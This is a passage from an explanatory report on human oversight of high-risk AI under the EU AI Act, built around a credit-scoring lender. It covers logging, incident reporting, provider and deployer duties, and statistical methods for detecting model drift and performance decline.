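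The provider can update the instructions, and some companies do. Twelve of the 20 Japanese inserts had been revised at least once, and two had reached their tenth edition. AESIA recommends keeping the information on a web page or similar channel, with a log of version changes, and giving deployers a contact point for reporting incidents. AESIA also reads item (c) as a duty to tell deployers about changes to the system, although the text covers only changes that the provider planned at the initial assessment.

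The law arguably requires updates as well. Instructions that omit a limitation the provider has since discovered are no longer "complete", at least for copies sold after the discovery. Article 13 is less clear about copies already in use, because it only requires that instructions "accompany" the system. In practice, Mamirov and colleagues found that major changes to AI models rarely lead to matching changes in their documentation.

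Updates also come late. If the lender relies on defaults to reveal the problem with the website, it will wait twelve months for the first results and make about 20,000 more loans in the meantime. The provider then has to find the cause, write a warning and get it to the officers.

Until then, the officer's best protection is a detailed baseline. The provider could state the usual approval rate, spread of scores and mix of applicants. Article 13(3) does not name these, though points (b)(ii) and (b)(vi) are broad enough to include them. With those figures, the officer could notice within weeks that far more applicants than usual were getting top scores, and could ask where those applicants had come from.

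## Who is meant to notice which failure, and from what records?

Even a credit officer who knows the usual approval rate sees only the applications they handle, which are often too few to reveal a decline in the system's performance.

Suppose the default rate rises from 5% to 7%. An officer who approves 20 loans a week would expect four of a month's borrowers to default at the old rate and five or six at the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The lender makes 1,600 loans in the same four weeks, so it would expect 80 defaults at the old rate and 112 at the new one. A simple statistical test would show that chance is an unlikely explanation for that difference.

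Counting also misses some failures. If a clerk types an income of €30,000 as €300,000, the mistake won't show in the lender's averages, but an officer with the payslip can see it immediately. Other failures are too rare for any one lender to recognise as a pattern. If a bug affects two applicants a month at each lender, each sees only a couple of odd cases, but a provider that hears from fifty lenders has a hundred examples a month.

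| Failure of the credit-scoring system | Who can notice it, and when | Records they need |
|---|---|---|
| An applicant's income has an extra zero | The credit officer, on the day | The application and the payslip |
| A broken data feed shows everyone's debts as zero | The lender's risk department, within days | Logged inputs |
| The system starts rejecting far more people with foreign credit histories | The risk department, within weeks | Logged inputs and scores |
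| Defaults rise from 5% to 7% | The risk department, after a year | Logged scores, matched with repayment records |
| A rare bug affects two applicants a month at each lender | The provider, once lenders report it | Reports or logs from many lenders |
| The system rejects people who would have repaid | Possibly nobody | Repayment records that do not exist, because these people got no loan |

### Dividing the work

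The Act divides these tasks between companies. The legal text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page requires the deployer to appoint competent overseers and to monitor the system's operation on the basis of the instructions for use. The lender is responsible for this monitoring as an organisation, so telling each officer to be careful is not enough. Article 26(3) lets the lender decide how to organise its staff for this.

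Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight into three kinds by how people intervene. Real-time overseers correct individual outputs before the outputs cause harm. Systemic overseers watch the system's behaviour over days or weeks, and may retrain it or change how people use it. Compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual obligations.

The main example is a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist corrects the tool's reports on individual patients and passes on any pattern of errors. A clinical safety officer follows the trends on a dashboard. A committee can then restrict the tool to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions and report the problem to the vendor. This all depends on the radiologist reporting errors as well as correcting them. If the radiologist only corrects them, those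 patients are protected, but the safety officer may go on believing that the tool works.

Gaube and colleagues often give the systemic role to developers, who know how to retrain a model. In lending, however, the lender has the repayment records, so it needs someone like the hospital's safety officer on its own staff.

The same person can use a system and oversee it. A credit officer who does both knows the case well but is under pressure to accept the score and move on to the next applicant. A separate reviewer has more distance but sees the file later. Appointing two overseers does not necessarily help: when Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse between two formally designated overseers. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns deployers that an organisational chart does not prove oversight.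 It recommends evidence such as a named reviewer, a trigger for intervention and a route for escalating problems.

Gaube and colleagues tried out the framework by filling in a template for four fields, including air traffic control and automated insulin delivery. This can expose gaps in a plan, but it does not show whether organisations using the framework catch more failures, which is still untested.

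The published contents list for prEN 18229-3, the CEN/CENELEC draft standard on human oversight, divides oversight into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring, according to what prompts a person to look. For the lender, a monthly check of rejected applications would be a retrospective review, and the "new business" label could trigger an intervention, but continuous monitoring suits a surgeon better than a credit officer.

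Other headings cover the reaction timeframe, situations where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and "overload and conflict". These are sensible topics, since an alert is useless if it comes too late or if the overseer already has fifty others to deal with. But the full draft is for sale, and the free contents list does not include how many alerts would count as an overload.

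### What the logs record

*Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by deployers and post-market monitoring by providers.

Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as software that looks for wanted people in a crowd. Those logs must cover the period of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Reviewers could use this information to find people the system wrongly matched, but not people it missed.

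The provider of a credit-scoring system has to decide for itself what to log. If it records only times and scores, the risk manager can see that scores are rising but not why. A more useful log would also contain the inputs, the software version and whether the officer followed the score. Each entry also needs a case number so that the lender can check its loan accounts to see whether the borrower later defaulted.

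CEN/CENELEC's draft standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, gives examples of events that include changes in inputs, data quality and the accuracy of predictions. An expected change that fails to happen also counts as an event, so the log could record that last night's update of debt data didn't arrive.

The draft requires logging capabilities that enable deployers to monitor the system, but a note on traceability refers only to "a competent authority or provider" reconstructing how the system was functioning. A provider that focused on this note might produce logs that its own engineers can read but a risk manager cannot. Such logs should not satisfy the requirement on deployers' monitoring, but it would be safer if the final standard made this explicit.

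Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for the lender, which learns about defaults after twelve. If it deletes the logs after six months, it will know which loans went bad but not what information the system had about the borrowers. The draft standard partly addresses this problem by requiring that, where a foreseeable harm is irreversible, logs be kept until people can identify the harm and trace its cause.

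### From the screen to the authority

Suppose a lender starts using a newly released scoring system in January 2028, after the rules for Annex III systems take effect. The provider updates the software on 14 February. On 6 March, a credit officer receives an application from a nurse who has a permanent job and has repaid two loans in Romania. The system gives the nurse a very low score. The officer disregards the score, approves the loan and tells the risk manager.

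Nobody has to contact an authority yet, because one strange score proves little. The risk manager then checks the logs. Before the update, the system recommended rejecting 35% of applicants with foreign credit histories. Since then it has recommended rejecting 70%, while the rate for everyone else has barely changed.

The lender now has to act under Article 26(5). If it has reason to consider that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use of the system. It does not need to know the cause first. The market surveillance authority is the national body that enforces the Act. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*, a law firm's copy of the relevant articles, shows that for regulated financial institutions this is normally the financial supervisor.

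Article 26(5) requires deployers to "suspend the use of that system", whereas the clinical lead in the radiology example stops using the tool only for the affected conditions. Read literally, the requirement would force the lender to assess every applicant by hand, including those for whom the system works well. A lender that foresees this has a reason not to examine its logs closely.

On 20 March, the lender concludes that its officers followed the system's advice and rejected dozens of people, probably in breach of EU equality law. This may be a serious incident, because that category includes infringements of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights. The category also covers deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The lender must immediately inform the provider, and then any importer or distributor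 and the authorities.

The lender could reasonably be unsure whether the incident qualifies. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many terms in the definition are undefined or vague. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that the Commission drafted guidance on the definition, took comments until 7 November 2025, and planned to publish a final version afterwards.

If it does qualify, the provider must report it to the authority under Article 73. The report is due as soon as the provider establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days at the latest. The 15 days run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, which leaves it unclear whether the lender's discovery starts the period. If it does, the provider has until 4 April. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for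 a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system during its investigation in a way that could affect later efforts to find the cause. The provider would therefore be wise to report the incident before experimenting with the February update.

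The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures. It must also inform the public bodies that protect fundamental rights. It can demand full access to the provider's documentation and the data used to develop the system. It can obtain the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and other checks have failed or proved insufficient.

The reporting deadlines start when someone becomes aware of the incident, so none would have started if the officer had accepted the nurse's score and nobody had compared the logs.

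The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changes who receives some incident reports. For example, a company that builds a hiring tool on its own general-purpose AI model must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for such systems. The AI Office then informs the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be where the incident happened. National authorities still supervise an employer that only uses the tool.

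### The provider's own monitoring

The lender in this example found the problem, but the provider should not rely on customer complaints alone. Article 72 requires it to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to use these data to evaluate whether the system still meets the requirements for high-risk AI. These include Article 14, so the provider should also find out whether overseers can still notice failures. The "new business" label, for example, isn't working if officers at several lenders keep following the score despite it.

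Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. For instance, a fraud filter might remove certain applicants before they reach the scoring system, so a change in the filter could alter the default rate even though the scoring software stayed the same.

The 2026 amendment kept these duties and changed only Article 72(3), on the monitoring plan. Hannes Snellman's copy still has the old wording, which required the Commission to adopt binding rules by 2 February 2026, with a template and a list of what each plan must include. The new wording requires the Commission to publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, and the recitals describe this template as voluntary. Providers must still have a plan and include it in their technical documentation.

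According to the recitals, the change lets providers tailor monitoring to their own organisation. That is reasonable, since a surgical robot and a credit-scoring system fail in different ways. However, lenders can no longer expect every provider's plan to cover the same list of elements. The guidance is also due only three months before the rules start to apply to credit scoring.

The amendment postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, which include Articles 12, 14 and 26, but not Articles 72 and 73, which are in Chapter IX. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* therefore gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for incident reporting, and the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert gives the same date for both articles in its entry on regulated products. Articles 72 and 73 probably bind hardly anyone yet, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in the postponed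 part, and most systems already on the market fall under the exemption for unchanged designs.

### Where information gets lost

Gaube and colleagues warn that monitoring suffers when signs of failure are hidden, delayed or fragmented across systems. The split between provider and deployer can cause all three problems.

If the scoring system runs on the provider's servers, the provider may hold all the scores while the lender holds all the repayment records. Neither can then calculate how often the system is wrong without the other's data. Article 26(6) does not help the lender, because it covers only logs under the deployer's control.

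The Act does not clearly oblige the lender to send routine results to the provider either. Article 72 refers to data that "may be provided by deployers", and Article 26(5) requires deployers to inform providers "where relevant". A careful provider would therefore require a monthly exchange of figures in the sales contract. It could also list the exchange as an oversight measure in the instructions for use, which the lender must follow.

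Both companies may have commercial reasons to withhold information from each other. The provider may regard its model and training data as trade secrets, and the Act gives authorities much more access to them than it gives deployers. The lender can see that the system rejects 70% of applicants with foreign credit histories, but it cannot check whether the training data included enough such people. It may have to rely on entering invented applications and comparing the scores. The lender may not want to share its default figures with a provider that also supplies its competitors.

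Data protection law restricts the exchange further. To find out whether the system treats an ethnic group unfairly, the lender may need to know which applicants belong to that group. The new Article 4a lets deployers of high-risk systems process such sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct certain biases, but does not oblige them to look for bias. Deployers must not pass the data on, and must delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The lender could probably still send the provider a table of rejection rates by group, provided nobody can identify individuals from it. The provider would then know about the problem, but would have to look for its cause without the individual records.

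Under Article 26(5), a bank fulfils its monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law, so a provider cannot assume that the bank tracks the particular figures requested in the provider's instructions. This rule mentions only monitoring, so a bank presumably still has to suspend a risky system and report incidents.

The largest gap concerns the police, because neither the deployer's duty to share information nor the provider's post-market monitoring covers law enforcement authorities' sensitive operational data. When police use facial recognition to search recorded footage for a suspect, they must document each use in the police file and submit annual reports to the authorities. But these provisions give the provider no right to see the files, so it may never learn that its system repeatedly misidentifies people.

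## How can a dashboard show that a system is getting worse?

A risk manager with both the scores and the repayment records still needs to know when the figures are bad enough to act on. *Human Oversight*, an engineering guide to Article 14, suggests dashboard warnings as one way for overseers to detect anomalies, and links point (a) to automatic tracking of drift and declining performance. It adds that automation can do little more than collect the figures, and that people must interpret them and decide what to do.

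The usual methods need only a system's inputs, its outputs and what happens afterwards, so they work even for an opaque model, one whose users cannot follow how it gets from input to output. What happens afterwards is the best evidence of failure, but it is also the last to become available.

### Counting known outcomes

The most direct method is to count how often the system was wrong. The lender from the earlier example can take the 400 loans it made in one week, wait twelve months, and check whether about 5% of the borrowers defaulted, as the provider said they would.

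The dashboard should also show the default rate for each group separately. Suppose 40 of the 400 loans each week go to self-employed people, and their default rate doubles from 5% to 10% while everyone else's stays at 5%. The overall rate rises only from 5% to 5.5%, which looks like ordinary weekly variation.

Another check is calibration, or how well the predicted probabilities match what happens. If the system gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 5% risk of default, about 50 of them should default. The lender can sort its old loans into bands by predicted risk and compare the predicted default rate in each band with the actual one.

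Calibration needs its own check because a system can lose it and still rank borrowers correctly. Suppose a recession raises everyone's risk by two fifths, so that borrowers with predicted risks of 2%, 5% and 10% now default at rates of 2.8%, 7% and 14%. The safest borrowers are still the safest, so any measure of ranking stays the same. But the lender now charges too little interest and approves people it would have refused if it had known their real risk. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) warns that this kind of mispricing is hard to detect from overall accuracy.

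### When is a bad week more than bad luck?

Even if a system is sound, the default rate will not be exactly 5% every week. A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, plots the weekly rate next to a limit that the rate would rarely exceed by chance alone. The usual limit is three standard deviations, or "three sigma", above the expected rate.

For a rate *p* among *n* loans, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here that is √(0.05 × 0.95/400), or about 1.09 percentage points, so the limit is about 8.3%. A week with 34 or more defaults exceeds the limit. If the system is sound, this happens by chance about once in nine years.

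Suppose the true rate rises to 7%. Defaults then average 28 a week, and they cross the limit in only about 14% of weeks. The alarm takes about seven weeks on average to go off (1/0.14), and one time in ten it takes more than fifteen.

A lower limit would raise the alarm sooner. At two sigma, the alarm goes off at 29 defaults and takes just over two weeks on average, but it also gives a false alarm every seven or eight months. A risk manager could tolerate that on one chart. With twenty charts for different groups and regions, there would be at least one false alarm in nearly half of all weeks.

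A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, does better by adding up evidence over several weeks. The lender picks a number halfway between the 20 defaults it expects at 5% and the 28 it expects at 7%, which is 24. Each week it adds the number of defaults to a running total and subtracts 24. If the total would fall below zero, it resets to zero:

*S*(this week) = max(0, *S*(last week) + defaults − 24)

Suppose four weeks bring 27, 30, 26 and 29 defaults. None of these reaches 34, so the control chart raises no alarm. The running total is 3 after the first week, then 9, 11 and 16. If the lender sets the alarm at 13, it goes off in the fourth week. With these settings, the average wait for an alarm at a 7% default rate falls from seven weeks to about four, and false alarms are still rare, at roughly one every ten years.

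These waits add to the label delay, the time between a system's output and when someone can know whether it was right, which is twelve months for this lender. The control chart would reveal the problem about 59 weeks after it began, and the CUSUM chart about 56. In the first year of the problem, the lender would make 20,800 loans, and about 416 more of them would default than it had expected. The CUSUM chart saves only three weeks, so the lender has much more to gain from finding earlier evidence.

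Some early evidence comes from borrowers, who often miss a payment before they default. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) lists such early outcomes among the signals lenders can monitor. It puts the usual wait to learn whether a consumer loan was repaid at 12 to 36 months. A chart of missed first payments could give a warning within weeks, but the lender needs to know the normal rate, so the provider should state it in the instructions for use.

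A worsening system is easier to detect in other fields, such as retail, where a shop learns within days whether a sales forecast was right. In *DriftGuard* (2026), a study of supply-chain forecasting, a detector that monitored forecast errors caught 92% of the changes but still needed 12 days to tell them from normal variation.

### Before the outcomes arrive

Each month, the lender could also have an experienced credit officer take 50 random files and compare the system's inputs and scores with payslips and bank statements. This would reveal wrong incomes and scores that make no sense, but not who is going to default. An audit can be more conclusive in medicine, because a second radiologist can often tell on the same day whether the system missed something on a scan.

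Small audits are better at finding problems than at measuring them. If 5% of files contain an error, a sample of 50 will include at least one such file 92% of the time. But the lender would expect two or three errors in that sample at a 5% error rate and five at a 10% rate, so it could easily mistake one rate for the other. The sample also has to be random. If officers choose files that look suspicious, they may find more errors, but they will not learn how common errors are across all files.

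Audits can also estimate how often the system rejects people who would have repaid, which repayment records never show. The lender could approve a small random share of the applicants the system would reject and see how many repay. It would lose money on some of these loans, and it would have to keep them small enough not to harm borrowers who cannot afford them.

Estimating performance from the model's own confidence takes fewer resources. If the system recommends approving someone with a 10% risk of default, it predicts a 90% chance that the person will repay and the recommendation will be right. The average of these chances over all approved loans is an estimate of how often approvals are right, available before anyone repays. For 400 approved borrowers whose risks average 5%, the method predicts 20 defaults, so 95% of the approvals would be right. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground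 Truth* (2026) describes the main open-source version of this method, confidence-based performance estimation.

There are several variants:

- *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) describes one that compares the model's average confidence on new cases with its average on test cases, and treats a drop in confidence as an equal drop in accuracy.
- *Not Your Grandfathers Test Set* (2020) sorts test cases into bins by confidence and records how often the model was right in each bin. If the model was right only 80% of the time when it was 90% confident, the method uses 80%. This corrects for overconfidence that already existed during testing.
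- Importance weighting gives more weight to test cases that resemble current ones. If self-employed people grow from 10% to 30% of applicants, each self-employed person in the test data counts three times as much.

All of these methods can fail badly if the world changes in a way that the inputs do not reflect. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that such methods commonly assume that only the mix of cases has changed, not the relation between inputs and correct answers. For the lender, this means assuming that a given type of applicant is as likely to default as before.

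That assumption fails in a recession. If an applicant has an income of €30,000 and a clean record, the system estimates a 5% risk of default both before and during the recession, because nothing in the file has changed. If the true risk rises to 7%, the estimated default rate stays at 5%. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* cautions that in such conditions, when the lender most needs a warning, confidence-based estimates typically make the model look better than it is.

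*Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport* (2023) notes that earlier work proved no method can reliably estimate performance without some assumption about the kind of change in the data.

Even when the assumption holds, results vary widely between methods. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) compared its own method with several others, using a simple linear model and changes in only a few inputs. Its method had a statistical power of 0.848 to detect a change in performance, compared with about 0.14 for the others. Before a lender relies on this year's estimates from such a dashboard, it should compare last year's estimates with the defaults that followed.

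### Comparing new inputs with old ones

Many dashboards track the inputs instead, because those are available immediately. This can reveal data drift, a change in the system's inputs compared with a reference period. For example, more young people may start applying for loans. Concept drift is a change in the relation between the inputs and the correct answer. A recession can cause it by making the same people more likely to default. If X stands for the inputs and Y for the correct answer, data drift is a change in P(X) and concept drift is a change in P(Y|X). Researchers often call data drift "virtual drift" and concept drift "real drift".

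Either kind of drift can be sudden, like a broken data feed, or gradual, like a recession. The survey *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) also includes recurring drift. If people borrow more every December, the lender should compare each December with the previous one, or it will get the same false alarm every year.

The population stability index (PSI) is a common measure of data drift in credit scoring. The lender divides an input into bands and compares the share of applicants in each band now with the share in the reference period. For each band, it multiplies the difference between the two shares by the natural logarithm of their ratio, and then adds up the results. Suppose each of five income bands used to contain 20% of applicants:

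| Income band | Reference share | Share now | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 10% | (0.10 − 0.20) × ln(0.10/0.20) = 0.069 |
| Second | 20% | 15% | (0.15 − 0.20) × ln(0.15/0.20) = 0.014 |
| Third | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Fourth | 20% | 25% | (0.25 − 0.20) × ln(0.25/0.20) = 0.011 |
| Highest | 20% | 30% | (0.30 − 0.20) × ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.135 |

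By the usual rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 means moderate change, and anything higher means a large change, so the 0.135 here is moderate. Some organisations use 0.2 as the alarm level.

A dashboard that displays only the index does not show whether the change is good or bad, which is what the risk manager most needs to know. In this example applicants have become richer, which probably makes them safer borrowers. The index would also be 0.135 if the shares ran the other way, from 30% in the lowest band to 10% in the highest.

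The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The share of applicants in the two lowest income bands has fallen from 40% in the reference period to 25% now. This gap of 15 percentage points is the largest at any boundary between bands. With 400 new applicants and a much larger reference group, chance would produce a gap of more than about 7 points only one time in twenty, so a 15-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

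When the lender applies these tests to one input at a time, it can miss changes in how inputs combine. Incomes and debts might each be distributed as before, even though the largest debts now belong to low earners instead of high earners. A third method can detect such changes by training a classifier to tell old applications from new ones, then testing it on applications it has not seen. If the two sets are equally large, accuracy of about 50% means the classifier has found no difference, while clearly higher accuracy means the applications have changed.

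*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) showed that this method can also identify which cases to inspect. The classifier can rank applications by how typical they look of the new period, and a person can read the top twenty. If a website is teaching people which answers raise their score, those twenty might have suspiciously similar answers. All three methods compare groups of cases, so flagging a single unfamiliar application requires different techniques.

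### Does a drift alert mean that the system is failing?

A dashboard often does not show whether a system is getting worse. In *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (2022), Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues monitored three sales-forecasting models in use at IBM's customers. They compared each model's inputs and predictions with the training data, and compared the forecasts with actual sales a week later. Every Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test they reported showed highly significant drift, yet the models' performance stayed stable.

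The main reason was the amount of data. With 332,000 cases in each of the two samples, even a gap of a third of a percentage point is statistically significant, so a test can correctly detect a change that is far too small to matter. However, the study covered less than a month, and none of the models got noticeably worse, so it could not show whether the tests would have warned of a real failure.

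Even a large change in the inputs can be harmless. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) gives the example of new cases that lie far from the decision boundary, on the correct side. If many more very rich people apply for small loans, the inputs change a lot, but the system will still be right to approve them. Similarly, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out that a shift in an input containing only random noise can trigger an alert but should not reduce performance.

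A lender shouldn't ignore data drift, because it can make a model less accurate. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (2022) reports an experiment, repeated 1,000 times, that introduced drift into standard datasets. Data drift alone significantly reduced accuracy in almost every combination of model and dataset. However, *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (Vaquet and Hinder, 2026) cites a recent study in which drift barely increased errors on real-world datasets. A lender can't determine in general whether drift will reduce accuracy, so it should treat an alert as a reason to investigate.

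The absence of an alert is even weaker evidence. Solozobov used a dataset of 1.37 million loans from Lending Club, an American lending platform, to train a simple model on loans made in 2008 and monitor it on loans from the next ten years. Four monitors tracked the inputs, the scores and the model's confidence. To simulate concept drift, Solozobov reversed the recorded outcomes of up to a quarter of the loans without changing the applications, and none of the monitors' readings changed.

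That result was inevitable, because the monitors never used the outcomes. But the same thing can happen outside an experiment. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) notes that a scorecard used in debt collection can look stable while inflation or higher interest rates make people less able to pay. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) simulated changes in data from a survey on mental health in the technology industry and found weaknesses in their model that standard statistical monitors did not reveal.

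The Lending Club data also show how an alarm can become useless by never switching off. Without simulated changes, the combined severity rating reached "critical" in 2011 and stayed there through 2018. From 2012, all four monitors were over their limits, so the combined score could not rise further, even though the default rate increased from 16% that year to 27% in 2017. Solozobov calls this a stress test, since a real lender would probably have updated its model. The lender would also have to update the reference period, or the alarm would stay on.

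### The cost of many tests

False alarms become more frequent when a dashboard tests many inputs. Suppose a system has 14 inputs and the lender tests each one every day, with a 5% chance of a false alarm per test. If the tests are independent, the dashboard will raise at least one false alarm on about 51% of days. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives each test a stricter limit of about 0.36%. This reduces false alarms to about 5% of days, but each test becomes less likely to detect a real change.

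*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) measured false alarms over a simulated 30-day monitoring period. Each day's data came from the same income dataset as the reference data, so every alarm was false. With an alarm level of 0.2 and 50 cases a day, the PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 150 cases a day it did so on about 12 days, and with 300 or more it never did.

With ten bands and 50 cases, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.18, so at least one of 14 inputs will almost always exceed 0.2. Our lender makes about 80 loans per working day, so a daily index would produce constant false alarms. A weekly index would be much more reliable.

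The KS test gave a false alarm on fewer than one of the 30 days, whatever the number of cases. Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the study's detailed results are identical with and without the correction. Fourteen uncorrected tests a day should have given false alarms on about half the days, so the software may have applied a correction in both cases.

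Singh then gradually raised people's ages in the data over ten days. When the shift reached 20 years, the KS test raised an alarm on 90% of the days, the PSI on 84% and the classifier on 46%. Maximum mean discrepancy, a more complex test that considers all the inputs together, never raised an alarm. With a shift of only five years, the KS test raised an alarm on 30% of the days and the classifier on none. Singh used one dataset and changed only one input, which favours tests that examine inputs separately.

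### Which detectors work best?

In an influential early study, Rabanser and colleagues compared methods for detecting changes in data, using altered images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. The best method applied KS tests to the model's outputs, with a Bonferroni correction. It detected 19% of the changes from 10 images, 47% from 100 and 79% from 10,000. The classifier that tells old data from new detected only 1%, 21% and 67% at the same sample sizes. Changes that affected just a tenth of the images were hard to detect.

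Rabanser and colleagues also found that the original training and test images in the digits dataset differed significantly, mostly because of how people had written the number six, but the difference did no harm. To tell harmful changes from harmless ones, they suggested having people label the cases that look most typical of the new data and checking the model's answers on those. This took a hundredth to a thousandth as many labels as checking everything. The lender could similarly use a drift alert to choose which files to audit first, alongside the random sample.

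More recent comparisons have mostly tested detectors that watch a model's errors. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, compared 14 detectors on seven real datasets. They added four types of change to the data, ran 50 trials for each combination of dataset and type of change, and ranked the detectors from 1 (best) to 14.

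One detector that used only inputs ranked first on every dataset when Cerqueira and colleagues suddenly scrambled the order of the inputs. When they changed the correct answers instead, its average rank was 13.1. CUSUM, which monitors errors, ranked between 5.6 and 11.9, depending on the type of sudden change. Two less familiar error-based methods, SEED and STEPD, were the most consistent. But the researchers assumed that the correct answer was available immediately after each prediction, so it is hard to tell from their rankings how soon a lender would get a warning.

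*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) tested ten error-based detectors on 16 datasets and found that none was best on every measure. ADWIN, which compares recent errors with earlier ones, ranked first for finding real changes but was prone to false alarms. DDM and Page-Hinkley gave fewer false alarms but reacted more slowly. CUSUM was among the fastest.

Gradual changes were generally harder to detect than sudden ones in both studies. The lender's estimated wait of four or seven weeks assumes that the default rate jumps from 5% to 7% overnight. If it rises gradually over a year, both charts will take longer to detect the increase.

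*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) presents a monitor designed to tell the two kinds of drift apart. It measures separately how far the inputs have moved and how far the relation between inputs and answers has changed. In simulated data, the monitor gave no false alarms in 40 runs and missed no changes in 30, while DDM raised false alarms in 80% of the runs in which nothing had changed. These are good results for a new method, but as Oda acknowledges, 40 runs without a false alarm are still compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to about 9%.

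Oda also measured the effect of label delay. When labels arrived immediately, the monitor detected concept drift after 1,300 cases. It took 2,300 cases when labels arrived 1,000 cases late, and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 cases late. The delay did not slow the detection of data drift, because that part of the monitor doesn't need labels.

Even a correct alert can lead to a bad response. Vaquet and Hinder studied models that reset themselves whenever a detector raised an alarm, testing 36 combinations of data, model and detector on simulated sudden changes. More false alarms went with more prediction errors in 26 combinations and with fewer errors in two. When the drift was mild, models that kept learning from new data without resetting often did as well as those that also reset. Vaquet and Hinder conclude that the response should depend on how severe the drift is, which supports having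 someone investigate before the system resets.

### What the overseer's screen should show

The risk manager and the credit officer need different screens. The risk manager's dashboard has to combine slow, reliable evidence with fast, uncertain evidence, and make clear which is which. In the second week of June 2029, it might look like this:

| Panel | What it shows | How old the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
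| Defaults | Loans made in the week of 5 June 2028: 29 of 400 defaulted. Single-week alarm: 34. Running total: 16, alarm at 13 | 12 months |
| Groups | Self-employed borrowers: 4 of 40 defaulted. Alarm: 7 | 12 months |
| Calibration | Predicted risk 5%, actual defaults 7% | 12 months |
| Missed first payments | 1.6% of borrowers, usually 1% | 1 month |
| Audit | 2 of 50 random files contained a wrong input | 1 month |
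| Estimated default rate | 5%, if similar applicants are as risky as before | Current |
| Inputs | Income: index 0.135, more high earners than usual | 1 week |
| Data feeds | Debt data last updated at 02:00 today | Current |

The age of the evidence matters because a reassuring default rate describes decisions the system made a year ago. A single green light for "performance" would hide that delay. In the table, the estimated default rate looks normal, but actual defaults have set off an alarm. A risk manager who knows the assumption behind the estimate can suspect concept drift, and the rise in missed first payments suggests that the problem is continuing.

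Each group needs its own limits. With 40 loans a week, a three-sigma limit allows up to six defaults, and a group whose true rate has doubled to 10% will exceed that in only about one week in ten. The dashboard should show a running total for small groups too. The provider has the test data, so it is usually best placed to set the initial limits. It should give the expected number of false alarms for each limit, so that the lender can judge whether its staff can handle them.

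The charts should also mark every software update and every change in lending policy. If rejections double the day after an update, the risk manager can see the likely cause at once. Each alert should include the input or group concerned, the direction of the change and who should look into it. A record of earlier alerts and what people found would show which kinds of alert tend to be false.

The credit officer needs very little of this, because a chart of income bands doesn't help in deciding whether to lend to the person on the phone. The officer's screen should show the date of the income data and labels such as "new business". If last night's debt update failed, it should also show a warning next to each affected score, with an instruction to check the applicant's debts by hand.

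## How can a system flag a case unlike anything it was trained on?

The "new business" label works because the provider already knew that the system misjudges new businesses. It doesn't help with applicants the provider didn't anticipate, such as someone living on instalments from a court settlement. That person's application may be an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the data the developers used to train and test the system. Unlike a drift test, a detector for such inputs has to assess each application separately, before the officer relies on the score.

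### Why a model can be confident without grounds

A classifier divides its confidence among the answers it was trained to give. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that tells cats from dogs and receives a picture of an airplane. The program has no "neither" option. If the airplane shares a feature that separates cats from dogs, the program may answer "cat" or "dog" with high confidence.

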